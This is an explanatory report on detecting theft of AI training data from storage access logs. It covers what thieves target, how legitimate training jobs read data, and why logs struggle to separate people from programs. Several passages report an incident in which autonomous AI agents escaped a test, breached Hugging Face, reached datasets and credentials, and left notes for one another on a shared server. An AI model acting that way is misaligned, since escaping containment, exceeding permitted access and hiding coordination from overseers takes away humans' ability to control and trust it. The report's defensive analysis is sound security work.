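# Detecting theft of AI training data from the way the data is read

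## What is training-data exfiltration, and who normally reads the data?

Training-data exfiltration is the theft of the data an organisation uses to build its AI models. *Exfiltration* means moving data without permission to a place its owner does not control. *Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (Sabir, Ullah and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader definition that also includes retrieving and copying the data. The owner still has the data afterwards, so often the only evidence is a record that some account read the files. But many accounts read the files every day. Most belong to programs, which have permission to read the files and read far more than any person could. An investigator has to know these ordinary readers before they can spot a theft.

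### What a thief might want

Pretraining text is the mass of web pages, documents and code from which a language model first learns. Much of it can be downloaded free from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the value comes from cleaning it. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection started with 245 billion pages and used its own parser, because open-source parsers often damage or drop mathematics and code. It also built separate filters for technical pages. By its own test, the standard filters would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the technical web text that it kept. A thief who copies the finished dataset skips all of that work. Another motive for theft, according to Sherman's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025), is that stolen data can help an attacker understand how a model behaves, and so how to attack it.

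Licensed collections are text, images or code that the developer obtained from a supplier under contract. Someone who steals a collection avoids paying the licence fee, and the supplier loses control of data it could have sold again.

Human ratings, which are people's judgements of which model answers are better, usually accompany examples written by specialists. This data is expensive to reproduce and can reveal what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields to produce it for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed a breach in spring 2026. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that the intruders had reached customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and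 OpenAI began checking whether any of its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*.

Customer records have value outside AI because names and licence numbers are useful for fraud. In autumn 2026 Uber disclosed that hackers had taken drivers' personal details from its account at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* reports that the theft affected at least 7,870 people across three US states. The records may not have been training data, but an AI supplier held them, and companies do train models on records of this kind.

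Logged conversations are chatbot exchanges that a company keeps and may later train on. They contain whatever users typed, including business plans and passwords. The Fireworks intruders also accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at Notion, which makes workplace software (Arghire, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, 2026). A leak at another AI service exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents (Abdullahi, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, 2026). There is some direct evidence that strangers mine such logs for secrets. Researchers at the security firm Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing traceable web addresses and credentials, and third parties later opened the addresses and used the credentials (BagheeraAltered, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used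 them*, 2026).

Two other thefts sound similar but leave different traces. One is stealing a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, whereas a few thousand customer records are worth having on their own. The other is getting a finished model to reproduce its training text, which *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls training data extraction. This requires only prompts to the model, so the attacker never accesses the stored dataset.

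### From web page to processor

This section uses Beam's pretraining data as its main example and adds details from other projects. Reflection took its 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and third-party providers. At this stage, transfer jobs read the data. These are programs that fetch the files and write them into the developer's own storage.

The next step, cleaning, involves many more readers. A parser extracted the text from every page. Another program computed a fingerprint of each text and discarded exact repeats, which left 97 billion documents. Three small classifiers scored those documents for mathematics, code and science. Reflection gave larger judge models only a random sample of several thousand documents per subject to grade from 0 to 4.

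People also read the data at this stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that human annotators helped identify which kinds of document, such as bank statements, did not belong in a collection of PDFs. An annotator doing that job properly may open the same files that a thief of personal data would open.

The same project cut 252.6 billion web documents down to 9.7 billion and sorted them into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, making 480 groups. This makes it normal for an approved program to read one topic and skip the rest, so a thief who does the same is harder to detect. The thief also finds the topic already separated from the others.

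Tokenisation turns the text into numbers, each standing for a word or a piece of one. A batch program reads the cleaned documents, converts them, packs them into sequences of equal length (16,384 tokens for Beam) and writes the result out as shards, large files that each hold one slice of the dataset. There are then at least two copies to guard. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) reports that tokenised data is 4 to 100 times smaller than its source, which would make it much easier to steal. The reduction looks smaller for text that is already clean. Olmo 3's web pool holds 36.5 trillion bytes and about 8.1 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.5 bytes per token, while a stored token number commonly takes two or four bytes.

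Some developers tokenise data during training rather than in advance. Böther, Wills and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zephon* that rewriting a petabyte-scale collection after every change to a filter is prohibitively expensive, and their software tokenises and packs the data while training runs. In this setup, the training job itself reads the plain text.

Staging is the copying of data to fast storage near the processors before training starts. Reflection kept Beam's prepared data in cloud storage and copied it to storage local to the computing cluster. *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data* (2026) describes a job script on the Frontier supercomputer that copies the dataset files to every machine's own drive when the job begins. If the dataset exceeds a set size, the job reads it from the shared file system instead. *Sharing a Fabric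 with Collective Communication* (2026) puts the time for a full copy of a 687 GB dataset at about 20 minutes. The system it describes fetches data on demand instead, partly because a short test run may never use most of what a full copy moves. A legitimate program may therefore copy a whole dataset at once and leave most of it unread.

The last reader is the data loader, the program that feeds batches of examples to the processors. It usually runs as several worker processes, each of which fetches, decodes and prepares its own batches (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, 2026). Some large systems split the job further. In *MegaScale-Data* (2025), one set of programs reads the individual sources and another assembles the batches, so a single training run can appear in the access records as many readers. The loader typically reads in a shuffled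 order, at a pace that depends on how fast the processors consume the batches.

### Three questions about any read

Each program in this chain normally works under a *service account*, an identity that an organisation issues to a program and not to a person. The storage system keeps an *access log*, the record of which identity read which data, when, from where and by what means. With those two things in hand, an investigator can ask three questions about a read:

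1. Did a program or a person make it?
2. How much did it cover?
3. Did the reader have permission?

Knowing whether a person or a program is reading the data does not establish what kind of account is in use or whether the reading is theft. A program that reads a whole dataset may not be a training job, and a person who reads a great deal may not be stealing. An engineer can run a script under a personal login, and an intruder can type commands under a service account.

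Real cases exist for all four combinations of answers to the first and third questions. Beam's data loader is an authorised program. In July 2026, an unauthorised program broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent system that gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Nolan's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (2026) reports that the agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from a test.

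Böther and colleagues describe an authorised reader, an engineer who has to inspect individual samples when the training loss (the measure of the model's error) suddenly jumps. An unauthorised reader might be a member of Lapsus$, an extortion gang known for stealing employees' logins and using them to reach data. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor. Mercor has not confirmed this, and how the gang would have got in is unclear.

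A *bulk download* is a copy of all or most of a dataset, made outside an approved job. *Filtered extraction* is a read that selects records by topic, customer, sensitivity or a similar attribute to take them. The Hugging Face agents seem to have been selective. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) counts five customer datasets among the material they reached, apparently connected with benchmark tests. By contrast, Beam's approved training run read the average token 1.7 times, because it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens from a mixture of 13.7 trillion distinct ones.

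Both definitions depend on approval or purpose, which can't be determined from the volume of data. Staging and a bulk download may move the same bytes and differ only in whether the transfer was approved. Similarly, an annotator may search for the same bank statements as a thief, but for a different purpose.

### Why access control does not settle it

Access control is the check a storage system makes before a read to confirm that the requesting identity may open the file. It stops everyone who lacks the right identity, but not a thief who has one.

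Thieves with valid identities either misuse their own access or work under someone else's identity. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on insider threats, uses the field's terms, calling the first group *traitors* and the second *masqueraders*. Neither group is rare. According to Verizon figures for 2019, cited by Sabir and colleagues, outsiders were involved in 69% of exfiltration incidents and insiders in 34%. The total exceeds 100%, presumably because some incidents involved both.

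The recent AI cases point more towards masqueraders. The hackers who took the Uber drivers' details used Fireworks' own internal credentials to open Uber's account. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the thieves stole access secrets and billing information in the first of two October break-ins at Fireworks. The Mercor breach began with malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library, and the attackers had written that code to steal credentials.

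The usual remedy is to give each identity as little access as it needs. That works well for a clerk who handles one region's customers. It works less well in a training store, because the data loader's service account needs to read the whole training mixture. Anyone who steals that account's credentials can read the whole mixture too, and the permission check will allow every request because the account is authorized to make it.

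An organisation can still look for theft in how accounts behave, by comparing new reads with a *baseline*, the past behaviour of the same account, role or job, and investigating those that do not fit. Sabir and colleagues give the example of e-mail, where a 20 MB attachment stands out if employees normally attach files of 1 to 10 MB. They also warn that malicious intent looks much like usual business. The e-mail example applies poorly to training data. Suppose a service account stages 687 GB whenever a job starts. A volume limit high enough to allow that job would also allow someone to copy every customer record in the store, if the records totalled less than 687 GB.

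## What does a legitimate training read look like?

A baseline helps only if ordinary reading follows a pattern that an investigator can describe. For *pipeline reads*, which approved programs make to prepare data or train a model, some of that pattern comes from how training works. The software usually shuffles the data by a fixed rule, so it can determine the full order of its reads before it opens the first file. How much of that order appears in an access log depends on the engineering, which varies widely between projects.

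### How one number fixes the reading order

A training program takes a small group of records, called a *mini-batch*, adjusts the model slightly to reduce its error on those records, and moves on to the next mini-batch. One complete pass over the dataset is an *epoch*. The program normally shuffles the records before each epoch, because models tend to learn better when every mini-batch is a random draw from the whole dataset. In a large run, several *workers* share each mini-batch. A worker here is a process that trains its own copy of the model on its share of the records. Several data-loading processes may feed each worker.

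The shuffle comes from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a random-looking sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* shows how PyTorch, a widely used training library, does the shuffle. The program adds the epoch number to the seed, uses the result to shuffle the list of record numbers, and deals the entries out to the workers in turn. With three workers, worker 0 gets the 1st, 4th, 7th and 10th entries, worker 1 gets the 2nd, 5th, 8th and 11th, and worker 2 gets the rest.

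Take a dataset of 12 records, A to L, in three shards: A–D, E–H and I–L. Three workers share mini-batches of three records, so each worker reads one record per step. Suppose the seed produces the order F L C I A J D H K B G E for epoch 0, and H C K E F A L B J G D I for epoch 1. (These orders are made up; a real generator would give its own.) The whole job then looks like this:

| Epoch and step | Worker 0 | Worker 1 | Worker 2 |
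|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 0, step 1 | F | L | C |
| Epoch 0, step 2 | I | A | J |
| Epoch 0, step 3 | D | H | K |
| Epoch 0, step 4 | B | G | E |
| Epoch 1, step 1 | H | C | K |
| Epoch 1, step 2 | E | F | A |
| Epoch 1, step 3 | L | B | J |
| Epoch 1, step 4 | G | D | I |

Anyone with the same software who knows the seed, the number of records and the number of workers can write out this table before the job starts. Each column is one worker's *read trace*, the ordered list of records it reads. With four workers instead of three, the overall order would stay the same but the columns would change.

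Every letter appears once in each epoch, but the columns are uneven. Worker 2 reads J and K twice and never reads B, D, F, G, H or L. The reads also jump between files. The first mini-batch, for example, needs one record from each of the three shards.

The once-per-epoch rule has a small exception when the records do not divide evenly among the workers. With 13 records and three workers, PyTorch either repeats the first two records of the shuffled list to make 15 or drops one record to make 12.

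In *Clairvoyant Prefetching for Distributed Machine Learning I/O*, Dryden, Böhringer and colleagues (2021) analysed the same pattern at full scale. They point out that training reads each sample (their word for a record) exactly once per epoch, and that anyone who knows the seed can predict which worker will read it and when, however far ahead. They say this holds for nearly all neural networks that learn from mini-batches.

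Their worked example is a standard training run on ImageNet-1k, a collection of 1,281,167 labelled photographs, with 16 workers and 90 epochs. Each photograph gets 90 reads in total, and each of those reads has a 1 in 16 chance of falling to any given worker. The number of times one worker reads one photograph therefore follows a binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(90, k) × (1/16)^k × (15/16)^(90 − k)

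Here C(90, k) is the number of ways to choose k epochs out of 90. A worker reads each photograph 90/16 times on average, or about 5.6. By the formula, though, chance alone will lead a worker to read about 31,635 of the photographs more than ten times and to miss about 3,800 entirely. A simulation gave 31,863 for the first figure. An investigator who counted only one worker's reads might conclude that somebody was especially interested in certain pictures. Adding up the counts from all 16 workers would remove the effect, since every photograph would then show 90 reads.

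Dryden and colleagues used the prediction to speed up training. Reading data took up to 85% of the running time in their large-scale ImageNet tests. Their software fetches each sample before a worker needs it and keeps the samples that a worker will use most often close to that worker, which made training up to 5.4 times faster. A defender could in principle compare the same prediction with the access log. However, the seed can be used to predict which worker will use a sample, not where the worker will get it. In their system, the worker may get the sample from its own drive or from another worker's memory, in which case the shared store receives no request for it.

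### How fast a text model reads

The pace of training reads is easier to calculate than one might expect. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, do it for ZAYA1, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters from the company Zyphra. Each training step reads

G × s × b bytes,

where G is the number of sequences in the mini-batch, s is the number of tokens in a sequence and b is the number of bytes per token. ZAYA1 used 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens at 4 bytes each. (Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, and ZAYA1's vocabulary has 262,272.) That makes 67,108,864 bytes, or 64 MiB, per step. A step took 2.5 seconds, so the run read about 27 MB per second.

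This is very slow for a large computing cluster. All the processors together read about 27 MB per second, or 215 megabits, which a good home broadband connection can carry. The rate is low because text is compact and the processors spend nearly all their time on arithmetic. Copying the 687 GB dataset mentioned earlier in 20 minutes takes about 570 MB per second, some 20 times as fast.

The number of read operations is less predictable than the number of bytes. Zyphra's engineers divide the 64 MiB into pages of 4,096 bytes, which gives 16,384 pages per step and about 6,554 page reads per second if the data is stored in perfect order. They multiply this rate by a scatter factor to account for small extra reads, such as looking up where a document begins. They put the factor at 1 to 2 for well-packed data and 2 to 8 for badly fragmented data. The same training job could therefore make between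 about 6,500 and 52,000 reads per second while consuming the same 27 MB per second.

A bigger cluster does not necessarily read faster. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the training of Apertus, an open Swiss language model. The 70-billion-parameter version processed about 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs, or roughly 3 million tokens per second in total. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 12 MB per second, so one pass over the project's 63 TB of tokenised data would take about two months. The real traffic may have been several times higher, because GPUs that share one copy of a model need the same mini-batch and may each fetch it.

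The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model put a heavier continuous load on storage than the 70-billion-parameter one, even though it ran on fewer machines. It needed less arithmetic per token, so it read the data faster. A limit on read speed that suits one model may therefore flag another model's normal training on the same data.

Some legitimate jobs read data much faster than a training run does. When the Apertus team tokenised its dataset, a single machine processed between 51 and 72 million tokens per second, at least 17 times the rate of the entire 4,096-GPU training run. In its best configuration, the job needed about 60 machine-hours to process the whole dataset.

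Recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on, also consume data quickly. *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements of three such models at Meta. Each eight-GPU machine took in 4.69 to 16.5 GB per second, roughly 170 to 600 times what the whole ZAYA1 run needed. These rates are for preprocessed data arriving at the GPUs, so the rate at the storage system could be quite different. Still, they show that slow reading is typical of large text models and not of training in general.

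Legitimate training runs don't always read data at a steady pace. Early Apertus runs varied widely in speed with identical settings, partly because thousands of processes were opening the same files and partly because unrelated jobs were using the same storage. Speeds became much more stable after the team moved the dataset to flash drives. An irregular pace in the log may therefore be due only to other jobs using the same storage.

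### When in a job the reading happens

Morris, Mistreanu and Louie (2026), in *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench*, recorded file activity over whole jobs. Their benchmark, NIO Bench, covers six types of model:

- a language model that they fine-tuned on Amazon reviews
- a small conventional network for a table of personal incomes
- a spiking network, which imitates the pulses of nerve cells
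- a vision transformer, which labels photographs
- a diffusion model, which generates images
- a reinforcement-learning program that learns to play Space Invaders

For each job, hooks in the Python code recorded every file operation and the phase in which it happened, such as tokenisation or saving. A Linux tool called strace also recorded every file request that any process made to the operating system.

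File operations were most frequent during preparation, when the job copied, tokenised and sharded its data. Loading the model and saving checkpoints (copies of the partly trained model) accounted for most of the remaining bursts. The training epochs took about 19,000 of the 22,000 seconds, and Morris and colleagues conclude that the processor is the main limit on training speed once the data is in place.

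That conclusion needs some qualification for the vision transformer, which read 118,000 photographs again in each of ten epochs. Strace counted about 12 million requests, but the Python hooks recorded only about 13 operations because separate data-loading processes did nearly all the reading. Whether an investigator would see this heavy reading therefore depends on where the logging takes place.

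The reinforcement-learning job read no dataset during training because the program generated its own data by playing the game. Other reinforcement-learning jobs may not follow this pattern, since reinforcement learning for a language model often starts from stored problems. For example, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes coding tasks built for this stage from competitive-programming references.

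NIO Bench is also very small. It ran on one RTX 3080, a graphics card made for gamers, and its language model used only about 5,000 text samples. The paper gives the total running time as about two hours in one place and about 22,000 seconds, or six hours, in another. Most reads finished in under a millisecond because the data was already in memory, and tens of terabytes would be much harder to keep there. The results are good evidence that different phases and model types read data differently, but they are not a basis for setting an alarm threshold in a large training store.

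### Why one template does not fit every job

Training on ImageNet for 90 epochs would give a monitor plenty of repetition to learn from, but large modern runs repeat their data much less. Beam's training run read each token only 1.7 times on average, and Zhao and colleagues found that Meta's production jobs typically need one epoch or less. In a single-epoch run, each worker reads its own slice of the data only once, so the access log contains no repeating cycle to identify the job as training.

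Training the same model on the same data can produce completely different requests, depending on how the data is fetched. *GetBatch* (Aizman, Gaikwad and Żelasko, 2026) compared three ways of fetching data for Canary-1B-Flash, an NVIDIA speech model trained on 85,000 hours of recordings. In the test below, 32 GPUs with 256 data-loading processes read from a storage cluster of 16 machines.

| Method | What the store receives | Median time per mini-batch | Time that 95% of mini-batches stay within |
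|---|---|---|---|
| Whole shards in sequence | One request for a whole shard | 244 ms | 431 ms |
| Random access | Hundreds of requests, one per recording | 935 ms | 3,669 ms |
| GetBatch | One request that lists every recording needed | 428 ms | 1,809 ms |

The whole-shard method is fastest here and also looks most like copying, since the program reads each file from beginning to end. It makes up for the lack of a true shuffle by interleaving several shards and picking records from a buffer in its own memory, so the log would show the order of the shards but not the order in which the model used the records. Random access exposes the shuffled order almost directly but takes hundreds of requests per mini-batch. GetBatch also selects recordings at random but asks for them in a single request. The list of recordings is in the body of that request, so a log that keeps only web addresses would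 not include it.

An alarm that counts requests per minute would therefore treat the same job three different ways. An engineer who switched from random access to GetBatch only to save time would cut the count by a factor of hundreds.

ZAYA1 separates shuffled reading from training. Idle machines collect the records the model will need next and pack them into a new shard, while training continues on the current one. When the current shard runs out, the training program loads the new one and reads it in order. The scattered reads that normally identify a shuffled training job therefore come from machines that are not training at the time.

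Long runs also reread data after a crash, because the program returns to its last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Apertus saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. At the 16.8 million tokens per step that the team used in its main scaling test, a crash just before a save would mean rereading about 4.2 billion tokens, or about 17 GB. A monitor designed for one read per record would detect a block of repeats.

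A rewind might also cause no repeated reads from storage. Zyphra set aside up to 1 TB of memory on each machine for recently used files, so the program could then read the repeated samples from memory, and the storage system would get no new requests until training passed the point it had reached before. But Zyphra's recovery software also automatically replaces machines that have faulty GPUs, and a replacement would presumably start with empty memory and fetch everything from storage again. For a while, a single faulty GPU was corrupting data and causing restarts about once a week.

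Other teams avoid the repeats by recording which samples a job has already used. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Audio-VAE Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 5 million hours of audio with a module that keeps such a record, so that an interrupted job can resume where it stopped. The record also gives an investigator a second account of what the job read.

Restarts also break one training run into many jobs. On the Swiss supercomputer, each job had a time limit, so the Apertus team chained jobs together, each continuing from the last checkpoint. The jobs shared a name, and a scheduler setting allowed only one of them to run at a time. Two jobs reading data under that name at once would therefore have been odd, though a long series of them was normal.

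Planned changes in the data can look as strange as failures. ZAYA1's first phase covered 8 trillion tokens, mostly web pages. The second covered 4 trillion, and Zyphra sharply increased the share of code and mathematics. The successor that Washbourne and colleagues describe then trained on 1.2 trillion tokens with a heavy emphasis on worked reasoning. Compared with the first phase, each later phase would look like a sudden concentration on a few subjects. Zyphra also raised the mini-batch from 16 million to 30 million tokens during training, which nearly doubled the data read in each step.

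Some software changes the mixture while the job is running. *Mixtera* (Böther, Graur and colleagues, 2025) presents a system whose central server indexes every record's properties, such as language, source and licence. The server sends each training machine a list of pointers, for example to samples 100 to 150 of a file, and the machine fetches those samples itself. If the mixture is fixed, the same query always produces the same order, as in the toy example.

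The order is harder to predict if the mixture responds to the model. Mixtera supports a method called Adaptive Data Optimization, which fits a curve to the model's error on each source:

L(n) = ε + β × n^(−α)

L is the predicted error after n training samples, ε is the error that would remain however much data the model was trained on, and β and α describe how large the removable error is and how quickly it shrinks. The method reads more from sources whose curves are falling fastest, with an adjustment for how much each source contributes to its own progress. It refits the curves during training, so to reconstruct the reads an investigator would need to know how the mixture changed during the run as well as the seed.

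### Jobs that read only part of the data

A training job can select records by several properties at once. An example query in the Mixtera paper selects only records with a Creative Commons licence and sets a mix of 70% JavaScript and 30% HTML. Such a job skips most of the store and reads repeatedly from two narrow categories.

Meta's recommendation data gives the best measurements of how selective normal training can be. The company stores it in huge tables. Each row records one occasion on which a service considered showing something to a user, and the columns hold *features*, facts such as which pages the user has liked. A training job chooses rows by date and columns by name. The files store each feature separately, so the job can read only the features it needs.

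Zhao and colleagues examined one late-stage training job for each of three models. The jobs used only 9 to 11% of the stored features, but those features made up 21 to 37% of the bytes in the chosen date ranges, because engineers prefer features that are filled in for more users and contain longer lists. The job on the largest table (29.18 petabytes) covered dates holding 25.94 petabytes and read 34% of that, or about 30% of the whole table. By the same calculation, the job on the smallest table read about 14% of it.

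This creates a problem for *coverage*, the share of a dataset's distinct records that an account has read. A job that reads a tenth of the columns in every row has 100% coverage because it has touched every record, but it hasn't read most of the data. Counting bytes gives a much lower figure. A monitoring system has to specify whether coverage is measured in records or bytes, and for tables like Meta's it probably needs both measures.

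The amount of data read also depends on the stage of the work. Meta's engineers try out ideas in hundreds or thousands of small jobs, each of which typically uses less than 5% of a table's samples. They then combine the best ideas into tens or hundreds of large jobs that need most of the table, and launch these within a short period. Many large jobs leave incomplete traces because they fail or because engineers stop them early when the results are poor. Compared with last week's small jobs, a large job would look like a huge increase in reading, even though it is the next stage of the same project.

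The columns change quickly. Over six months, engineers proposed 14,614 new features for one of the three models. Six months later, 1,650 of them were active in production and 1,933 were being phased out. A list of the columns a normal job reads would soon be out of date.

People read these tables selectively too. Meta's engineers often run interactive queries on them while designing new features.

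## Can access logs show whether a program or a person made a read?

An access log can usually show what kind of account and software made a read. It is much less useful for showing whether a person initiated the read, because people also read data through software. A storage system answers requests from a browser, a script and a training job in the same way. No standard log has a field for whether somebody chose a particular read or a program would have made it anyway. Investigators have to infer this from indirect signs such as the account and the timing, all of which can have innocent explanations.

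### What the different logs record

Large training datasets usually sit in an *object store*, a service that keeps each file as a named object for programs to fetch over the network. Parts of the data may also pass through databases and ordinary file systems, and each system keeps its own kind of access record.

| System | What its log can hold | What the log usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Object store | Identity, object name, time, network address, client software, result, often bytes sent | Which records inside a shard the reader used |
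| Database | Account, time, text of the query, running time, sometimes the number of rows returned | Which rows the query returned |
| File system | User number, process, file name, type of operation | Reads of data already in memory |
| Network | Source and destination addresses, times, bytes | File names and, if the traffic is encrypted, the contents |

Many of these logs are off by default. Amazon's CloudTrail automatically records administrative actions, such as the creation of a bucket (a named container for objects), but customers have to enable the logging of individual object reads and pay extra for it. Google Cloud leaves its Data Access logs off for most services, with the BigQuery database as the main exception. Microsoft's Azure doesn't log individual storage reads until the customer sets up logging. An organisation that has never changed these settings may be unable to prove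 who read the contents of a bucket.

The entry below is invented, but its fields resemble those in real cloud logs.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 November 2026, 02:13:07 UTC | When the store handled the request |
| Identity | loader-prod | The service account that training jobs use |
| Delegation | engineer-12, then job-launcher, then loader-prod | A personal account borrowed the launcher's identity, which then borrowed the loader's |
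| Credential | Temporary, expires at 03:00 | A short-lived pass and not a permanent key |
| Address | 10.20.4.17 | A machine on the internal network |
| Client software | python-requests | A general-purpose Python library, according to the client itself |
| Method | Read object | The request was for data and changed nothing |
| Object | pretrain-v3/shard-00417 | One shard of a pretraining dataset |
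| Bytes sent | 1,073,741,824 | The whole shard, 1 GiB |
| Result | Success | The permission check allowed the read |

This entry could record a read by either a program or a person. A service account read the shard through a Python library at two in the morning, which suggests a program, but the chain of identities starts with engineer-12's personal account. Engineer-12 may have scheduled a job before going home, or may have been typing commands at the time. Someone with engineer-12's stolen password could produce the same entry. The client software would be a useful clue if the real data loader normally used a different library, but the investigator would need other entries to check that.

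### Reads that are missing or carry the wrong name

Caches cause the most obvious gaps in access logs. Wikidata, the free database of facts that supports Wikipedia, caches each answer from its query service for five minutes. Identical requests during that time don't reach the underlying database, so a log kept there would miss them. Staging, in which a job copies a dataset to local drives, creates a bigger gap for training data. A thief can then copy the dataset from those drives, and the object store's log will contain only the original, approved transfer.

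Readers who share an account appear under the same name in access logs. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes an internal server from which AI agents fetched software packages. Many research workloads used the same credential for this server by design. In May 2026, agents began leaving notes for one another on the server, which required only the shared credential. A log that identified readers only by credential could not have shown which workload wrote or read a note.

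Temporary credentials expire, typically within hours, so a stolen one soon stops working. But when someone uses one, the access log may name only a role and a session. To find out who was using the session, an investigator needs a second log that records who requested the credential. The investigator must also get to both logs before they are deleted. Wikidata's operators, for example, delete their detailed query records after three months.

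Application records and system records can also differ greatly for the same read. NIO Bench's hooks in the Python code, for example, missed most of the vision transformer's reading. On SkyServer, the public website for a large astronomical catalogue called the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, the number of events recorded for an ordinary visitor's click also depended on the log. Singh, Gray and colleagues (2006) found in *SkyServer Traffic Report* that opening the home page produced 20 web requests if the browser had nothing saved. A popular command for drawing an annotated picture of the sky sent more than a dozen queries to the database, and some ready-made searches left no query text in the log.

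A web application commonly queries its database under its own account, so the database log attributes every visitor's read to one program, even when the visitor is a person. SkyServer's documentation distinguishes web logging from what it calls service logging, which records individual queries and file downloads in more detail. An investigator may need both kinds of log to connect a visitor with the data that visitor received.

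Logging software sometimes fails. Bugs at SkyServer left about 770,000 database queries without a network address, roughly 5% of those Singh and colleagues analysed.

### Three attempts to separate people from programs

Public databases provide the best measurements, because their operators can share logs that a company would keep secret. Users of these databases mostly write queries, whereas a training job mostly fetches shards, so the figures below are only a rough guide to training stores.

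Singh and colleagues studied SkyServer's traffic from 2001 to 2006. After they removed routine status checks, it came to 171 million web requests and about 16 million database queries. They grouped the requests from each network address into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than 30 minutes. They then removed search-engine crawlers, which made up half of all sessions. They recognised crawlers by the name of the client software or by a visit to robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers.

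The team tried to separate people from the remaining programs by timing and by the variety of requests, but wrote that they "despaired of an automatic way to recognize human users and bots". They instead used a crude rule, counting a session as human if it showed no obvious sign of a program, lasted between one minute and eight hours, and contained at least four page views or queries. About half a million of the 3 million sessions qualified, but a script that ran for ten minutes without obvious signs of being a program could easily have qualified too.

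Twelve years later, Bielefeldt, Gonsior and Krötzsch (2018), in *Practical Linked Data Access via SPARQL*, made more progress with Wikidata, which users and applications query in a language called SPARQL. They called a query *organic* if it met somebody's immediate need for information and *robotic* if a program fetched the data unsupervised for further processing. An organic query did not have to be written by a person. For instance, an application might send one when someone who didn't know SPARQL existed clicked on a map.

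They first sorted queries by client software, counting those from browsers as organic and all others as robotic. They then replaced the specific values in each query with placeholders to reveal its *template*, and looked for browsers sending large numbers of near-identical queries. Some queries also contained a comment identifying the tool that sent them. In later work on the same service, the team inspected any browser client that sent more than 2,000 queries of one type in four weeks, and reclassified it as robotic if the queries came in irregular bursts.

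Of 211.7 million valid queries from the summer of 2017, 658,890 (0.31%) were organic. The International Center for Computational Logic's *Wikidata SPARQL Logs* extended the collection to seven four-week periods ending in March 2018, with about 575 million queries in total. The organic share rose from 0.3% in the first period to 1.1% in the last.

The third attempt had no client names, because the operators had withheld them for privacy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Secrets in SPARQL Session Level*, took the logs of ten public databases and removed every user who sent more than 30 queries in any 30 minutes. They then removed sequences of queries that used the same template and changed only the values. That left 0.64% of the queries, from 10.6% of the users.

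| Study | Evidence used | Share judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Client software, visits to robots.txt, session length and size | About 17% of sessions |
| Bielefeldt and colleagues | Client software, query templates, comments | 0.31% of queries |
| Zhang and colleagues | Request rate, query templates | 0.64% of queries |

None of these teams had a list of correct answers, so nobody knows how many of the "human" reads really came from people. A rule that labelled every Wikidata query robotic would agree with the first Wikidata split 99.7% of the time and find no people. Bielefeldt and colleagues did have one good check on their split, which had not used the time of day. The organic queries followed a strong daily rhythm, with most activity during the European and American day and evening, while the robotic queries did not.

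Many of the 3.5 million organic queries came from applications, although *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026), which starts from those queries, describes them as sent by human users. In the 2017 study, WikiShootMe, a tool for finding nearby places to photograph, sent 57,564 of the 658,890 organic queries.

### How much each signal is worth

The type of account that made a read is easy to check, but an intruder can easily use the expected type. On Google's cloud, each virtual machine can act through a default service account, often with broad permissions. According to Datadog's *Anomalous data access via possible script tool from service account*, attackers frequently target these accounts once they can run code on a machine. An attacker typing commands then reads data as a service account. An engineer who logs into a training machine to fix a fault may do the same.

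A log entry that names a Python library as the client software is fairly good evidence that a program made the read, but one that names a browser proves little. The client supplies its own name, and programs often pretend to be browsers, for example to get past a firewall. People have little reason to disguise a browser as a script. At SkyServer, a single program that checked a registry for changes made 42 million requests under the name of Internet Explorer, more than a third of all the requests that seemed to come from browsers. At Wikidata, one client that identified itself as a browser sent exactly the same query three million times.

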